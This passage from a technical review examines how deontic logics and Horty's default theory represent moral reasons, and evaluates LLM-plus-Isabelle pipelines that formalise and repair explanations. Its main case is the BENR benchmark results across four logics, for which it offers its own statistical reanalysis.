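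4. So none of the best s-worlds contains t, which means that O(¬t/s) is true.

If O expresses reasons, line 4 tells us that the first symptom is a reason for the patient not to have the second.

### From a reason to a verdict

*All-Things-Considered Ought via Reasons in Justification Logic* (Faroldi and Protopopescu, 2023) gives an example in which you have promised to meet a friend at three. On the way, a biker falls and is badly hurt, and no one else is there. You can't both help the biker and keep the appointment.

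Suppose a translator writes O(meet/promise) for the obligation to meet given a promise, and O(help/injury) for the obligation to help given an injury. If the promise and the injury are both settled facts, and each act is possible and avoidable, then factual detachment in DDL_CJ gives two actual obligations, Oₐ(meet) and Oₐ(help).

If Oₐ A only means "there is a reason to do A", both results are true, but the proof doesn't show what you ought to do overall. If it means "you ought to do A, all things considered", then Oₐ(meet) is false, because you ought to help the biker. On that reading, the detachment axiom means that every reason to do an act makes it what you ought to do, all things considered, provided the fact that gives the reason is settled and the act is possible and avoidable.

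In KD, the same two reasons lead to a contradiction if the premises also state that you can't do both actions in any world. DDLE avoids the mistake because it has no factual detachment, but it also lacks the link between considerations and verdicts, which was half of the case for O(A/F).

Detachment is harmless when only one reason applies, or when someone has weighed the competing reasons before the proof begins and found none strong enough to matter. The formula then means that F is a *decisive* reason, which is a stronger claim than that F is a reason.

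### Closure and agglomeration

Nair and Horty use a speed limit to show why closure under consequence is attractive for reasons. If a law gives drivers a reason to stay under fifty miles per hour, it also seems to give them a reason to stay under a hundred, although no law mentions a hundred.

But it also brings back the problem with the Red Cross and the cat. If an infection is a reason to give a patient penicillin, closure makes it a reason to give penicillin or arsenic. For KD and DDLE, it seems adequate to reply that the second reason only derives from the first and adds nothing to it. That reply doesn't seem adequate for DDL_CJ, where the explosion makes it obligatory to give arsenic if the doctor doesn't give penicillin.

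Agglomeration combines two reasons into a reason to do both things. Smith's country requires her to join the military or perform alternative service, and her religion requires her not to join the military. It seems to follow that she has a reason to perform alternative service. We can derive this by combining the two reasons and then applying closure.

A headache can be a reason to take one painkiller and a reason to take another without being a reason to take both, since the combination might be dangerous. If a translator writes these reasons as O(x/headache) and O(y/headache), both DDLE and DDL_CJ make it obligatory to take both drugs. KD does too if the reasons are written as O x and O y.

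Together, agglomeration and closure can turn conflicting reasons into a reason to do something unrelated. Suppose you have promised Sam to meet him for a drink, and promised Melissa not to meet him. By closure, you have a reason to meet Sam or throw him into a canal. Agglomeration combines this with your reason not to meet him, and closure then gives you a reason to throw Sam into a canal. Because reasons do conflict, Nair and Horty conclude that one of the two principles must be rejected. DDLE can block the argument by keeping the two promises under separate conditions, but DDL_CJ can bring them under one condition by strengthening, and the argument then goes through.

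### What the notation leaves out

O(A/F) is either true or false, so it can't express the weight of a reason. DDLE's ranking doesn't supply weights either, because it ranks worlds rather than reasons. A translator could record the results of weighing by writing a separate obligation for each combination of facts, but ten facts would require 1,024 obligations, and the list wouldn't explain any of the results.

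Reasons can also add up. Nair and Horty describe a man invited to a wedding at an inconvenient time. He wouldn't go just to see his aunt Olive, or just to see his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see them both. Suppose we write this as three conditional obligations: to stay at home if Olive is going, to stay at home if Petunia is going, and to go if both are going. DDLE accepts all three, but by the asparagus argument they imply that if Olive is going, Petunia ought not to. In DDL_CJ, strengthening extends each obligation to stay at home to the case where both aunts are going, so it conflicts with the obligation to go.

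No formula means "G undercuts F", that is, "G stops F from being a reason", either. The closest is ¬O(A/F ∧ G), which means that A is not obligatory given F and G. This can also be true when G merely outweighs F. In Farjami and colleagues' central case, the model wrote the undercut as an obligation to treat given the confusion, but the confusion isn't a reason to treat.

### Horty's alternative: reasons as default rules

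John Horty's theory, set out in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and in a 2012 book of the same name, begins with rules instead of obligations. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, restate it compactly. A default theory has three parts:

- W is a set of background facts, written in ordinary logic.
- D is a set of default rules of the form X → Y. The arrow doesn't mean "if X, then certainly Y". It means that X supports Y.
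- < is a priority ordering, where δ₁ < δ₂ means that rule δ₂ has priority over rule δ₁. The ordering is transitive, no rule has priority over itself, and some pairs of rules may have no ranking at all.

A scenario S is any selection of rules from D. The following definitions depend on which scenario we are considering:

- A rule is **triggered** if W and the conclusions of the rules in S together imply its premise.
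- A rule is **conflicted** if W and those conclusions imply the negation of its conclusion.
- A rule is **defeated** if there is a triggered rule with higher priority whose conclusion, together with W, implies the negation of its conclusion.

A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is proper if it contains all of its binding rules and no others. (Horty's full definition also excludes rules that support only themselves, such as X → X.) A reason is the premise of a triggered rule.

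In Baum and colleagues' example, an artificial agent has to cross a narrow bridge. Somebody is standing on it, and the agent would push them into the water by crossing. Somebody else is already drowning, and the agent can reach them only by crossing. The rules are:

- δ₁: person on the bridge → wait
- δ₂: person drowning → rescue

Rescue has priority, so δ₁ < δ₂. W contains both facts and the information that the agent can't both wait and rescue. There are four scenarios to check:

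| Scenario | Binding rules | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | δ₂ | No |
| δ₁ | None | No |
| δ₂ | δ₂ | Yes |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | None | No |

In the scenario with δ₁ alone, δ₂ is conflicted because the agent is waiting, and δ₁ is defeated because δ₂ has priority. In the scenario with both rules, the conclusions contradict W, so both rules are conflicted. The only proper scenario is the one with δ₂ alone, so the agent ought to rescue the drowning person. But δ₁ is still triggered, so Horty's theory can still represent the person on the bridge as a reason to wait, even though that reason is outweighed.

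Without the priority, there would be two proper scenarios, one for waiting and one for rescuing. Horty develops two deontic logics for such conflicts. On the conflict account, you ought to do whatever at least one proper scenario supports, so the agent ought to wait and also ought to rescue. On the disjunctive account, you ought to do only what every proper scenario supports, so the agent ought to wait or rescue. (Baum and colleagues swap these two labels, as does *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).)

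Horty represents an undercut as a rule whose conclusion is that another rule is out. A rule no longer counts as triggered if W and the conclusions of S imply that it is out.

A case that Nair and Horty take from Joseph Raz shows how this works. Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school would give his son an excellent education, but Colin worries that sending him there would undermine his own support for public education. He has also promised his wife to consider only their son's interests. We can write three rules:

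- δ₁: excellent education → send him
- δ₂: harm to Colin's support for public education → don't send him
- δ₃: promise to his wife → δ₂ is out

Suppose δ₁ < δ₂. Without the promise, δ₂ defeats δ₁, and Colin ought not to send his son to the school. With the promise, δ₃ excludes δ₂, so δ₂ can't defeat δ₁. The only proper scenario then contains δ₁ and δ₃, and Colin ought to send his son. The priorities haven't changed, and the promise hasn't become a reason in favour of the school. If Colin's wife released him from the promise, a fourth rule could exclude δ₃ and restore δ₂.

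This produces the result that neither DDLE nor DDL_CJ did: a new fact removes a reason if it undercuts that reason, but not if it only outweighs it. Horty also avoids the problem with Sam and the canal, because closure and agglomeration apply to the conclusions within a scenario and not to the reasons. Smith's two reasons still lead to the conclusion that Smith ought to perform alternative service, without creating a third reason for it.

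Horty's basic theory takes the priorities among rules as given, although he has a more complex version in which rules can also establish priorities among other rules. Combining reasons is harder. The two aunts together need a separate rule with its own priority, and Nair and Horty knew of no successful general account of how the strength of a combined reason depends on its parts. John Pollock's rival theory also covers some cases that Horty's doesn't, such as a witness who testifies to his own unreliability. Horty also allows a weaker reason to undercut a stronger one, which Pollock thinks is impossible.

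### Logics with a symbol for reasons

Another approach adds reasons to the language. Faroldi and Protopopescu write t:A for "t is a reason to do A", and compare reasons with a relation ≻, meaning "stronger than". Their axiom OA → (t:A ≻ s:¬A) means that if A is obligatory all things considered, the reasons for A are stronger than the reasons against it. In the biker example, the injury is a stronger reason than the promise, so you ought not to keep the appointment.

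A logic in which t:A means that t is a reason for A can distinguish undercutting from outweighing. If B undercuts t, then t is no longer a reason for A, which is written B → ¬t:A. If B outweighs t, it supplies a stronger reason for ¬A. But the logic is classical, so new information can't withdraw a premise. Someone who has already asserted t:A and then learns an undercutting B is left with a contradiction, so the translator has to know about the undercut before writing down the reason.

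Their models also treat a reason as the set of statements it supports, so two reasons that support exactly the same statements are the same reason, with the same strength. This seems wrong when a solemn promise and a passing remark favour the same act. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) describes a related system that combines explicit reasons with default rules, so that later information can defeat a reason.

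Knoks and Streit write !X for "there is a reason for X", and keep separate lists of requiring and justifying reasons. For the collapsing building, they derive that you must save Alice or Bob, that you ought to save both, and that you may keep your legs. A single obligation operator can't distinguish all three. However, !X doesn't include the fact that provides the reason, so it can't show which consideration an undercut removes.

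Some recent deontic logics allow obligations to have exceptions. Piazza and Sabatini's *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (2025) attaches "unless" conditions to norms, as in "you ought to return what you borrowed unless it is a weapon and its owner has gone mad." Parent ranks worlds both by how ideal they are and by how normal they are, so an exception no longer has to be forbidden. An obligation that holds under a general condition then also holds by default under a narrower one, unless a more specific obligation conflicts with it.

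These logics would handle an undercut better than DDLE or DDL_CJ, but they are still logics of obligation. In Parent's ranking, someone who follows the more specific rule hasn't violated the general one. That is the right result in the asparagus example, but it is less convincing in Emma's case, because you still owe her an apology after rescuing Max.

### Do reasons or obligations come first?

Philosophers also disagree about whether reasons explain obligations or the other way round. T. M. Scanlon treats the idea of a reason, a consideration that counts in favour of something, as basic. Mark Schroeder explains reasons through desires, but he also explains what we ought to do through the weight of our reasons. On this view, obligations come from reasons. An outweighed reason still matters because it doesn't depend on the verdict about what we ought to do.

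John Broome reverses the order, taking "ought" as basic and saying that a reason is part of an explanation of what you ought to do. This fits the ordinary use of "reason" to mean an explanation, as in "the reason the bridge collapsed". When the explanation involves weighing, a reason for an act is a fact weighed in favor of that act. Broome thinks some oughts don't come from weighing, such as the requirement not to hold contradictory beliefs.

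Scanlon and Schroeder have to explain why some reasons require an act while others only justify it. Broome has to explain what it means for a fact to count on one side of a weighing explanation, and critics suspect that this idea already assumes the notion of a reason.

If Scanlon and Schroeder are right, defining reasons through obligations gets the order of explanation backwards. Obligations could still encode reasons, just as we can read the temperature from the height of the mercury in a thermometer even though the temperature explains the height.

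Broome explains reasons through ought, but O(A/F) does not express a reason in his sense, because it states a condition and his account requires an explanation. For example, Jones ought to help his neighbours when it is Tuesday, but not *because* it is Tuesday. A logic would need an operator for "because" to express a reason in Broome's sense, and none of the four logics has one.

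## How a model is made to write and repair proofs in a chosen logic

None of the four logics has a symbol for a moral reason, so the language model has to choose how to represent one when it first translates the explanation, and it can choose differently each time a proof fails. Farjami and colleagues took their procedure from Faithful-Refiner, a system that Quan and colleagues built for first-order logic in 2025, and adapted it to other logics.

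### One cycle of the procedure

The procedure starts with a premise, an explanation and a hypothesis in English. If it succeeds, it ends with an explanation, often rewritten, from which Isabelle can prove the hypothesis.

| Step | Who does it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse | Language model | The English sentences | The grammatical role of each part |
| 2. Translate | Language model | The parsed sentences | A file with the explanation as axioms, the premise as an assumption and the hypothesis as the goal |
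| 3. Check syntax | Isabelle, then the model | The file | Error messages, then a corrected file |
| 4. Test for contradiction | Isabelle, then the model | The file with "False" as its goal | If "False" is provable, a file with repaired axioms |
| 5. Search | Sledgehammer | The file with its real goal | A proof, which ends the procedure, or no proof |
| 6. Sketch | Language model | The file and a list of implications | A proof in small steps, with the justifications left blank |
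| 7. Locate the failure | Sledgehammer | The sketch | A step that it cannot prove |
| 8. Rewrite | Language model | The failed step and the plan behind it | A new explanation in English |

The cycle then starts again with the new explanation. Quan and colleagues allowed up to ten cycles, and Farjami and colleagues allowed three refinements.

Faithful-Refiner's translations have a variable for the action itself. For example, "Ada kicked the ball" would become:

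∃x e (Ball(x) ∧ Kicked(e) ∧ Agent(e, ada) ∧ Patient(e, x))

Here e is the kick, the agent is whoever kicks, and the patient is whatever gets kicked. After translating, the model also checks the quantifiers against what it knows about the world. One example in the prompt for this check replaces "every" with "some" in the translation of "Many consumers feed at more than one trophic level", although neither word means "many".

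Isabelle automatically finds the syntax errors in step 3. Some are missing brackets, and others are type mismatches, as when the file declares a predicate for events and then applies it to a person. The model has up to five attempts to correct them.

For step 6, the model lists the propositions in the explanation and the relations between them, and a mathematics program called SymPy works out what else follows. From "if it is raining, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, kids cannot play outside", SymPy derives that kids cannot play outside if it is raining. The model uses these implications to plan the sketch, and Sledgehammer tries to justify each step.

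One of Quan and colleagues' examples has the hypothesis "Some viruses have a coating of phospholipids." The original explanation had two sentences:

1. Some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins.
2. Proteins are sometimes coats of a virus.

The sketch began with a virus that has such an envelope, and its next step was that the envelope is a coating. Sledgehammer couldn't justify this step, because nothing in the explanation connected envelopes with coatings. The model added two sentences, one of which was that an envelope can be considered a type of coating. In the next cycle, Sledgehammer found a proof from that sentence and sentence 1. The procedure keeps only the sentences that a proof uses, so it could discard the others.

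The formula for the hypothesis also changed. It linked the coating to the phospholipids with the predicate "Of" in the first cycle and "Component" in the second. The change did no harm here, because the model made the same change in sentence 1. But it shows that the model retranslates the hypothesis in every cycle, so the goal of the proof can change while the English stays the same.

### What changes with the logic

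Farjami and colleagues used the same prompts for parsing sentences and generating explanations in every logic, and adapted only the other prompts. They did this so that differences in the results would come from the logic and not from different readings of the English.

Their overview of the pipeline doesn't quite fit this description. In the overview, the parser finds subjects, verbs and objects for FOL, words such as "must" and "may" for modal logic, and clauses with "if" or "unless" for conditional logic. If the parsing did differ in this way, some of the differences between logics could arise before the model writes any formulas.

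The feedback also differs between logics. A typical message for first-order logic is "Missing premise about Agent", while one for conditional logic is "Conditional norm not detachable". The second message suggests what kind of repair to make.

The experimenters choose the logic in all of these runs. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) instead studies systems that combine solvers dynamically.

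The KD prompt tells the model that it is an expert in modal logic and lists the notation: the usual symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if", the operators O, F and P, and the brackets for validity. It then gives six instructions. The model should:

1. use propositional constants, which are single letters such as p and q, for atomic actions
2. use the same letter again if the same action or concept comes up in another sentence
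3. ignore tense and auxiliary verbs unless they express obligation or permission
4. use "and" only when both parts are true, and "or" only for alternatives
5. use "if" for conditionals, definitions and explanatory links
6. label each formula with a comment

In the first worked example, "You must stop the car" becomes O p, where p stands for "you stop the car".

A second prompt contains the whole KD theory in Isabelle's language, and the model has to extend it. It declares each letter as a new constant and adds each sentence of the explanation as an axiom, with the English sentence in a comment above it. For the inference from "you must submit the assignment" to "you may submit the assignment", the model's addition might look like this:

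```
consts submit :: "τ"

theorem hypothesis:
  (* Premise: You must submit the assignment. *)
  assumes asm: "⌊O submit⌋"
  (* Hypothesis: You may submit the assignment. *)
  shows "⌊P submit⌋"
```

This file needs no added axioms, because obligation implies permission in KD. But Isabelle ignores the comments, so a formula could differ in meaning from the sentence above it without causing an error.

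In this experiment, KD has an obligation operator that FOL lacks, and its prompt also lets the model translate a whole clause as one letter. In FOL's event style, "you stop the car" needs an event, an agent, a patient and predicates for all of them, and each has to match the other formulas for a proof to succeed. A higher success rate for KD could therefore be partly due to its simpler translations rather than its theorems about obligation.

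None of the six instructions covers reasons. A model that follows them could turn "the benefit is a reason to treat" into a single letter. It could also read "is a reason to" as an explanatory link and write benefit → O treat, which at least connects the benefit with an obligation. But if the model also writes refusal → O ¬treat, and benefit and refusal are both true, the two obligations contradict each other in KD. Isabelle can then prove "False" in step 4, and the model has to change its axioms. The contradiction test therefore discourages the model from using KD's obligation operator for conflicting reasons, but it has no such effect in DDL_CJ, where the same two obligations are consistent.

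### Earlier systems and their results

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first system in this line, Logic-Explainer, which explains why acts such as "I crushed the frog" are morally wrong. GPT-3.5 predicted which moral norm the act violated, wrote an explanation, and translated the explanation into rules for a solver. The solver worked backwards from each possible violation to the facts.

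One of the norms prohibits physical harm to animals. The explanation stated that a frog is an animal, that crushing is a kind of compression and that compression is a pushing force. The solver allowed approximate matches between words, so it could accept "pushing force" as "physical harm" with a similarity score of 0.823. Stroking a frog also involves a pushing force, so the solver could use the same match to classify stroking as prohibited.

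An explanation counted as valid if the solver derived the violation the model had guessed. When the solver and the model disagreed, the model supplied missing premises and revised its guess. After three rounds, 65.1% of the explanations were valid for 166 easier statements and 55.2% for 145 harder ones. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step, the rates were 22.9% and 10.3%. But accuracy in naming the violated norm improved only from 0.545 to 0.576 on the easier statements and from 0.541 to 0.591 on the harder ones. The procedure was much better at making the explanations consistent with the model's moral judgments than at correcting those judgments.

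Later that year, *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presented Explanation-Refiner, which replaced this solver with Isabelle, whose proofs are exact. Its task was to repair human-written explanations from three datasets. The explanations in e-SNLI are about everyday scenes and have one sentence each. Those in QASC and WorldTree answer science questions and typically have two sentences in QASC and one to sixteen in WorldTree. With GPT-4, the share of valid explanations rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree.

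The same experiments show that a bad translation can easily look like bad reasoning. With an older open model, Llama 2, Explanation-Refiner reached only 7% on e-SNLI. When GPT-4 translated and Llama 2 still planned the proofs and rewrote the explanations, the figure rose to 65%.

Faithful-Refiner added the parsing step, the quantifier check, the contradiction test and the SymPy implications. Quan and colleagues compared it with Explanation-Refiner on 100 cases from each dataset. The figures below are percentages of valid explanations.

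| Dataset | Model | Explanation-Refiner, final | Faithful-Refiner, before refinement | Faithful-Refiner, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 41 | 95 |
| e-SNLI | GPT-4o | 71 | 39 | 89 |
| QASC | DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 17 | 90 |
| QASC | GPT-4o | 26 | 10 | 79 |
| WorldTree | DeepSeek-V3 | 31 | 7 | 73 |
| WorldTree | GPT-4o | 13 | 9 | 56 |

Faithful-Refiner was also cheaper to run. On e-SNLI, DeepSeek-V3 needed an average of 9.5 calls to the model per refined explanation, down from 27.7.

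These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Explanation-Refiner did worse here with GPT-4o than it did in 2024 with the older GPT-4. Compared with those 2024 results, Faithful-Refiner with GPT-4o improves by only 5 points on e-SNLI (from 84%), 24 on QASC (from 55%) and 19 on WorldTree (from 37%).

All of these systems influence the model from outside, through prompts and error messages. In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) instead changed the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations for pairs of proofs, one in English and one in symbols, and looked for directions in which the two sets of activations varied together. Strengthening the activations along those directions while the model reasoned in English improved accuracy on logic benchmarks by 1.6 to 11 points for five models with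 3 to 13 billion parameters. Putting three worked examples in the prompt did better than this method in 11 of the 20 comparisons. The method works without a prover but doesn't produce a checked proof.

### What a failed step tells the model

To find out how much the feedback matters, Quan and colleagues replaced it with a pass or fail. GPT-4o's success rate on WorldTree fell by 39 points, from 56% to 17%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell by 32 points. Removing the syntax repairs lowered GPT-4o's rate by 32 points, and removing the implications lowered it by 18. On e-SNLI, pass-or-fail feedback lowered GPT-4o's rate by only 6 points. This makes sense if the feedback helps mainly by showing where the problem is, since a one-sentence explanation has few places where a problem could be.

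Removing the quantifier check made little difference to the success rate, and GPT-4o did 4 points better on QASC without it. A check on meaning doesn't necessarily make proofs easier to find, so the success rate is a poor measure of whether the check works.

More detailed feedback can help further. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model answered questions about which actions a machine must take, and a solver checked the answers. Final accuracy was 55.4% without feedback, 58.5% when the model was told only that its answer was wrong, 80.0% when the feedback listed the violated requirements, and 98.5% when the feedback also included a counterexample, a concrete situation that showed the error.

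A failed proof step is less informative than a counterexample, because it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The step may follow from the axioms even though the search didn't find a proof in time. Explanation-Refiner, for example, stopped the prover after 65 seconds. The prover can also give different results for the same file, so *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), a later study that uses the same repair method, takes a majority vote over several runs. If a valid step is reported as failed, the model may add a premise that the argument doesn't need. Isabelle's Nitpick tool could help by finding a counterexample, which would confirm that the step doesn't follow.

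Even when the gap is real, the feedback doesn't determine what should fill it. In one of Explanation-Refiner's cases, the premise described a woman looking through a photo album, and the hypothesis was "There is a lady with a book." The model first added that a woman can be referred to as a lady and that a photo album is a type of book. The proof still failed, so the model added that if a woman is looking through a photo album, she is with a book. This addition completed the proof, but it comes close to restating the inference it was supposed to explain.

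In factual cases, people can at least check whether the additions are true. Those who checked Explanation-Refiner's output found false sentences in about 2% of GPT-4's refined explanations on QASC and none on the other two datasets. One false sentence defined all tetrapods as having four limbs, but snakes are tetrapods and have none.

Moral additions are harder to check, because the missing premise may be the very principle that people disagree about. Suppose you promised to buy somebody lunch. The explanation states that the promise is a reason to buy it and that there is no reason against buying it, and the hypothesis is that you ought to buy it. If the proof fails at the last step, any of these sentences could complete it:

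- If you have a reason to do something and no reason against it, you ought to do it.
- You ought to keep every promise.
- If you promised to buy lunch, you ought to buy lunch.

The first is a general principle about how reasons lead to obligations, though not everyone would accept it. The second is false if you sometimes ought to break a promise to save a life. The third just repeats the inference. The prover would accept any of them with a suitable translation. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that each of their model's repairs is only "one possible path" to a proof, and they didn't test whether people would find it the most natural one.

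The choice also affects which sentences stay in the explanation. If the model adds the second or third sentence, the proof no longer needs the claim that the promise is a reason. Faithful-Refiner keeps only the sentences that the proof uses, so it would delete that claim, and the final explanation wouldn't mention any reason.

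## Success rates in four logics on 103 moral and logical cases

Farjami and colleagues ran this procedure on 103 cases, with two language models and four logics. Both models did worst in FOL and best in KD. On the bioethics cases, the difference between KD and DDL_CJ is too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison is more relevant to moral reasons because DDL_CJ, unlike KD, can express a reason as a conditional obligation.

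### The BENR cases

Farjami and colleagues built a new dataset called Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning (BENR). They adapted 15 of its cases from earlier datasets. The type of reasoning in a case's explanation determines where the case belongs:

- **Classical logic (5 cases).** The hypothesis follows from the premises by ordinary logic alone.
- **Common sense (10 cases).** The explanation depends on two expressions having the same meaning, such as "killing is wrong" and "one shall not kill".
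- **Default reasoning (17 cases).** The explanation relies on an unstated assumption about the world or about morality, such as that one should not do what is bad. Some of these cases also involve a moral reason.
- **Modalities (24 cases).** These concern logical relations between notions such as necessity and possibility, or obligation and permission. Some involve conditional obligations and factual detachment.
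- **Bioethics (47 cases).** The explanation uses general principles to identify reasons, resolves any conflict between them, and arrives at what one ought to do.

The bioethics cases fall into five folders:

| Folder | Cases | Content |
|---|---|---|
| From principles to reasons | 12 | Only one reason is relevant |
| Undercuts | 3 | For example, a patient is too confused for a refusal to count |
| Conflict within one principle | 9 | For example, you can't benefit everybody with limited resources |
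| Conflict across principles | 10 | For example, a patient refuses a beneficial treatment |
| Euthanasia | 13 | More complex cases, meant to resemble real choices |

Twelve of these cases have no conflict, so an obligation operator can stand for the reason without much risk. Only three are in the undercut folder. Undercuts also resolve some of the conflicts in the other folders, but the paper doesn't report how many. It also doesn't report separate success rates for the five folders, so the results don't show how well either model handled undercuts.

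Another limitation is that the hypothesis is meant to follow in every kind of case described, so a system that could prove anything would score 100%. The contradiction test rules out proving everything from a contradiction, but DDL_CJ can still produce unwanted obligations without one, through the deontic explosion. BENR would be a better test if it also included false hypotheses, such as "You ought not to give this treatment" for the confused patient.

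### Overall results

An attempt succeeds if Isabelle proves the hypothesis from the original explanation or after at most three refinements. The numbers of refinements and times below are averages over successful attempts.

| Logic | Model | Successes out of 103 | Refinements | Seconds | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOL | GPT-4o | 41 (39.8%) | 0.83 | 104 | 2.9% |
| FOL | DeepSeek | 44 (42.7%) | 0.91 | 109 | 3.9% |
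| KD | GPT-4o | 80 (77.7%) | 0.60 | 59 | 1.9% |
| KD | DeepSeek | 79 (76.7%) | 0.43 | 65 | 7.8% |
| DDLE | GPT-4o | 53 (51.5%) | 0.64 | 65 | 12.6% |
| DDLE | DeepSeek | 62 (60.2%) | 0.60 | 69 | 16.5% |
| DDL_CJ | GPT-4o | 77 (74.8%) | 0.71 | 50 | 5.8% |
| DDL_CJ | DeepSeek | 63 (61.2%) | 0.65 | 60 | 19.4% |

Many proofs needed no refinement. DeepSeek's 79 successes in KD took about 34 refinements in total, so at least 45 used the original explanation.

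Syntax errors may explain most of the difference between the two models in DDL_CJ. The error rates correspond to 20 cases for DeepSeek and 6 for GPT-4o. If all of these cases failed, they make up half of DeepSeek's 40 failures, and the success rates without them are 76% for DeepSeek (63 of 83) and 79% for GPT-4o (77 of 97). DeepSeek may therefore have had more trouble with the notation of DDL_CJ than with the reasoning.

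In FOL, about sixty cases failed per model, but only three or four of them had syntax errors. In the rest, Isabelle could read the file but couldn't find a proof.

### Results by type of case

Farjami and colleagues report percentages for each type of case, converted here to counts. Each cell lists GPT-4o's count first, then DeepSeek's.

| Type | Cases | FOL | KD | DDLE | DDL_CJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
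| Classical logic | 5 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 3 / 4 |
| Common sense | 10 | 8 / 9 | 5 / 7 | 6 / 7 | 5 / 4 |
| Default reasoning | 17 | 12 / 9 | 13 / 14 | 11 / 10 | 15 / 9 |
| Modalities | 24 | 11 / 14 | 22 / 21 | 14 / 15 | 15 / 15 |
| Bioethics | 47 | 6 / 7 | 36 / 32 | 18 / 25 | 39 / 31 |

The paper gives GPT-4o a success rate of 76.74% on default reasoning in KD, which is impossible because no whole number of successes out of 17 produces that figure. Thirteen successes would be 76.47%, so someone probably swapped two digits. With 13 in that cell, every column adds up to the published totals.

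With both models, FOL succeeded on at least two more of the ten commonsense cases than any other logic did. Ten cases is a small sample, so this is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that FOL favours commonsense reasoning.

DDLE's whole lead over FOL comes from bioethics, where FOL did very badly. Outside bioethics, FOL and DDLE each succeeded 35 times out of 56 with GPT-4o and 37 times out of 56 with DeepSeek.

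KD's high score on modalities is surprising because this group includes cases about necessity and conditional obligation, and KD, unlike DDLE and DDL_CJ, has no operator for either. Factual detachment might explain part of the difference, because it is automatic in KD if the translator writes F → O A, but it is invalid in DDLE and requires extra premises in DDL_CJ. Some failures in DDLE and DDL_CJ may therefore be correct results for the formulas the model wrote, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a logic represents the English better.

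KD also needed the fewest refinements overall, but not in bioethics, where GPT-4o averaged 0.69 refinements in KD and 0.67 in DDLE, and DeepSeek averaged 0.72 in KD and 0.61 in DDL_CJ. DeepSeek's overall average in KD is low in large part because all 21 of its successes in the modality cases needed no refinement.

### Do conditional obligations help with moral reasons?

Farjami and colleagues argue that DDL_CJ has an advantage because it represents reasons "directly as conditional norms", which helps the system resolve conflicts and derive a verdict. If this is right, DDL_CJ should do better than KD on bioethics. It did with GPT-4o, by 39 cases to 36, but it did slightly worse with DeepSeek, by 31 to 32.

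A success rate from 47 cases is only a rough estimate of how a system would do on similar cases in general. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual formula for error bars often makes them too narrow on small benchmarks. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, and treating each part of a benchmark separately. For the bioethics cases, the 95% Wilson intervals are:

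| Logic | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| FOL | 6–25% | 7–28% |
| KD | 63–86% | 54–80% |
| DDLE | 26–53% | 39–67% |
| DDL_CJ | 70–91% | 52–78% |

The intervals for KD and DDL_CJ overlap heavily. (With only three cases, as in the undercut folder, even a perfect score would have an interval from 44% to 100%.)

Both logics were tested on the same 47 cases, so overlapping intervals are not enough to tell whether one is better. A paired test uses the shared cases by counting only those where one logic succeeded and the other failed. If the two logics were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that succeeded in any of these cases.

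With GPT-4o, DDL_CJ succeeded on three more cases than KD. The strongest evidence for DDL_CJ would be if only three cases had different outcomes under the two logics, and DDL_CJ succeeded on all three. If each logic were equally likely to be the one that succeeded, the chance of either succeeding on all three would be 1 in 4, so the *p*-value is at least 0.25, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the split was 11 to 8, the most even one that fits the totals, *p* is about 0.65. With DeepSeek, the totals differ by a single case, which is no evidence of a difference between the logics.

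This doesn't show that the two logics are equally good. If DDL_CJ's true lead were six percentage points, a paired test would need at least about 120 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and several hundred if the two logics often succeeded on different cases.

The calculations also somewhat overstate the strength of the experiment's evidence. They treat the cases as independent, but the 13 euthanasia cases all concern the same practice, so a model that can formalize one may well be able to formalize others. Farjami and colleagues also report only one success rate for each combination of model and logic. They used the models' default settings, which normally involve some randomness, so another run could easily change the result by a few cases.

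The DDLE results are further evidence that conditional obligations don't always help. Like DDL_CJ, DDLE has a symbol for "given F, A is obligatory", but GPT-4o succeeded on only 18 bioethics cases in DDLE, compared with 36 in KD. This difference is statistically significant (*p* < 0.01) regardless of how many cases it succeeded on in both logics. DeepSeek also did worse in DDLE, with 25 successes compared with 32 in KD, but its results are less conclusive. GPT-4o also did much better in DDL_CJ than in DDLE (*p* < 0.001), so if conditional obligations do help, it may be only when the logic also allows factual detachment.

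Even a clearly higher success rate for DDL_CJ wouldn't show that writing reasons as O(A/F) helped. The paper describes how the model formalized reasons in only one case, the confused patient. It doesn't report how often a model wrote a reason as O(A/F) in the other cases, or whether it succeeded more often when it did. A model working in DDL_CJ might have used the conditional operator for reasons in most of its 39 successes, or in only a few. Someone could find out by reading the files and marking how each one represents a reason.

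### Why did FOL do so badly?

The gap between FOL and KD in bioethics is too large to be explained by chance (*p* < 0.0001 for both models, no matter how many cases succeeded under both logics). But the two conditions also differ in ways other than their logic.

FOL's formulas describe events in detail, while KD's can use one letter for a whole clause. Longer explanations give FOL's formulas more chances not to match each other. Quan and colleagues found this pattern when they checked first-order files from the earlier pipeline by hand. With the syntax repairs switched off, GPT-4o made variable errors in 16% of files for e-SNLI's one-sentence explanations and in 56% for WorldTree's longer ones.

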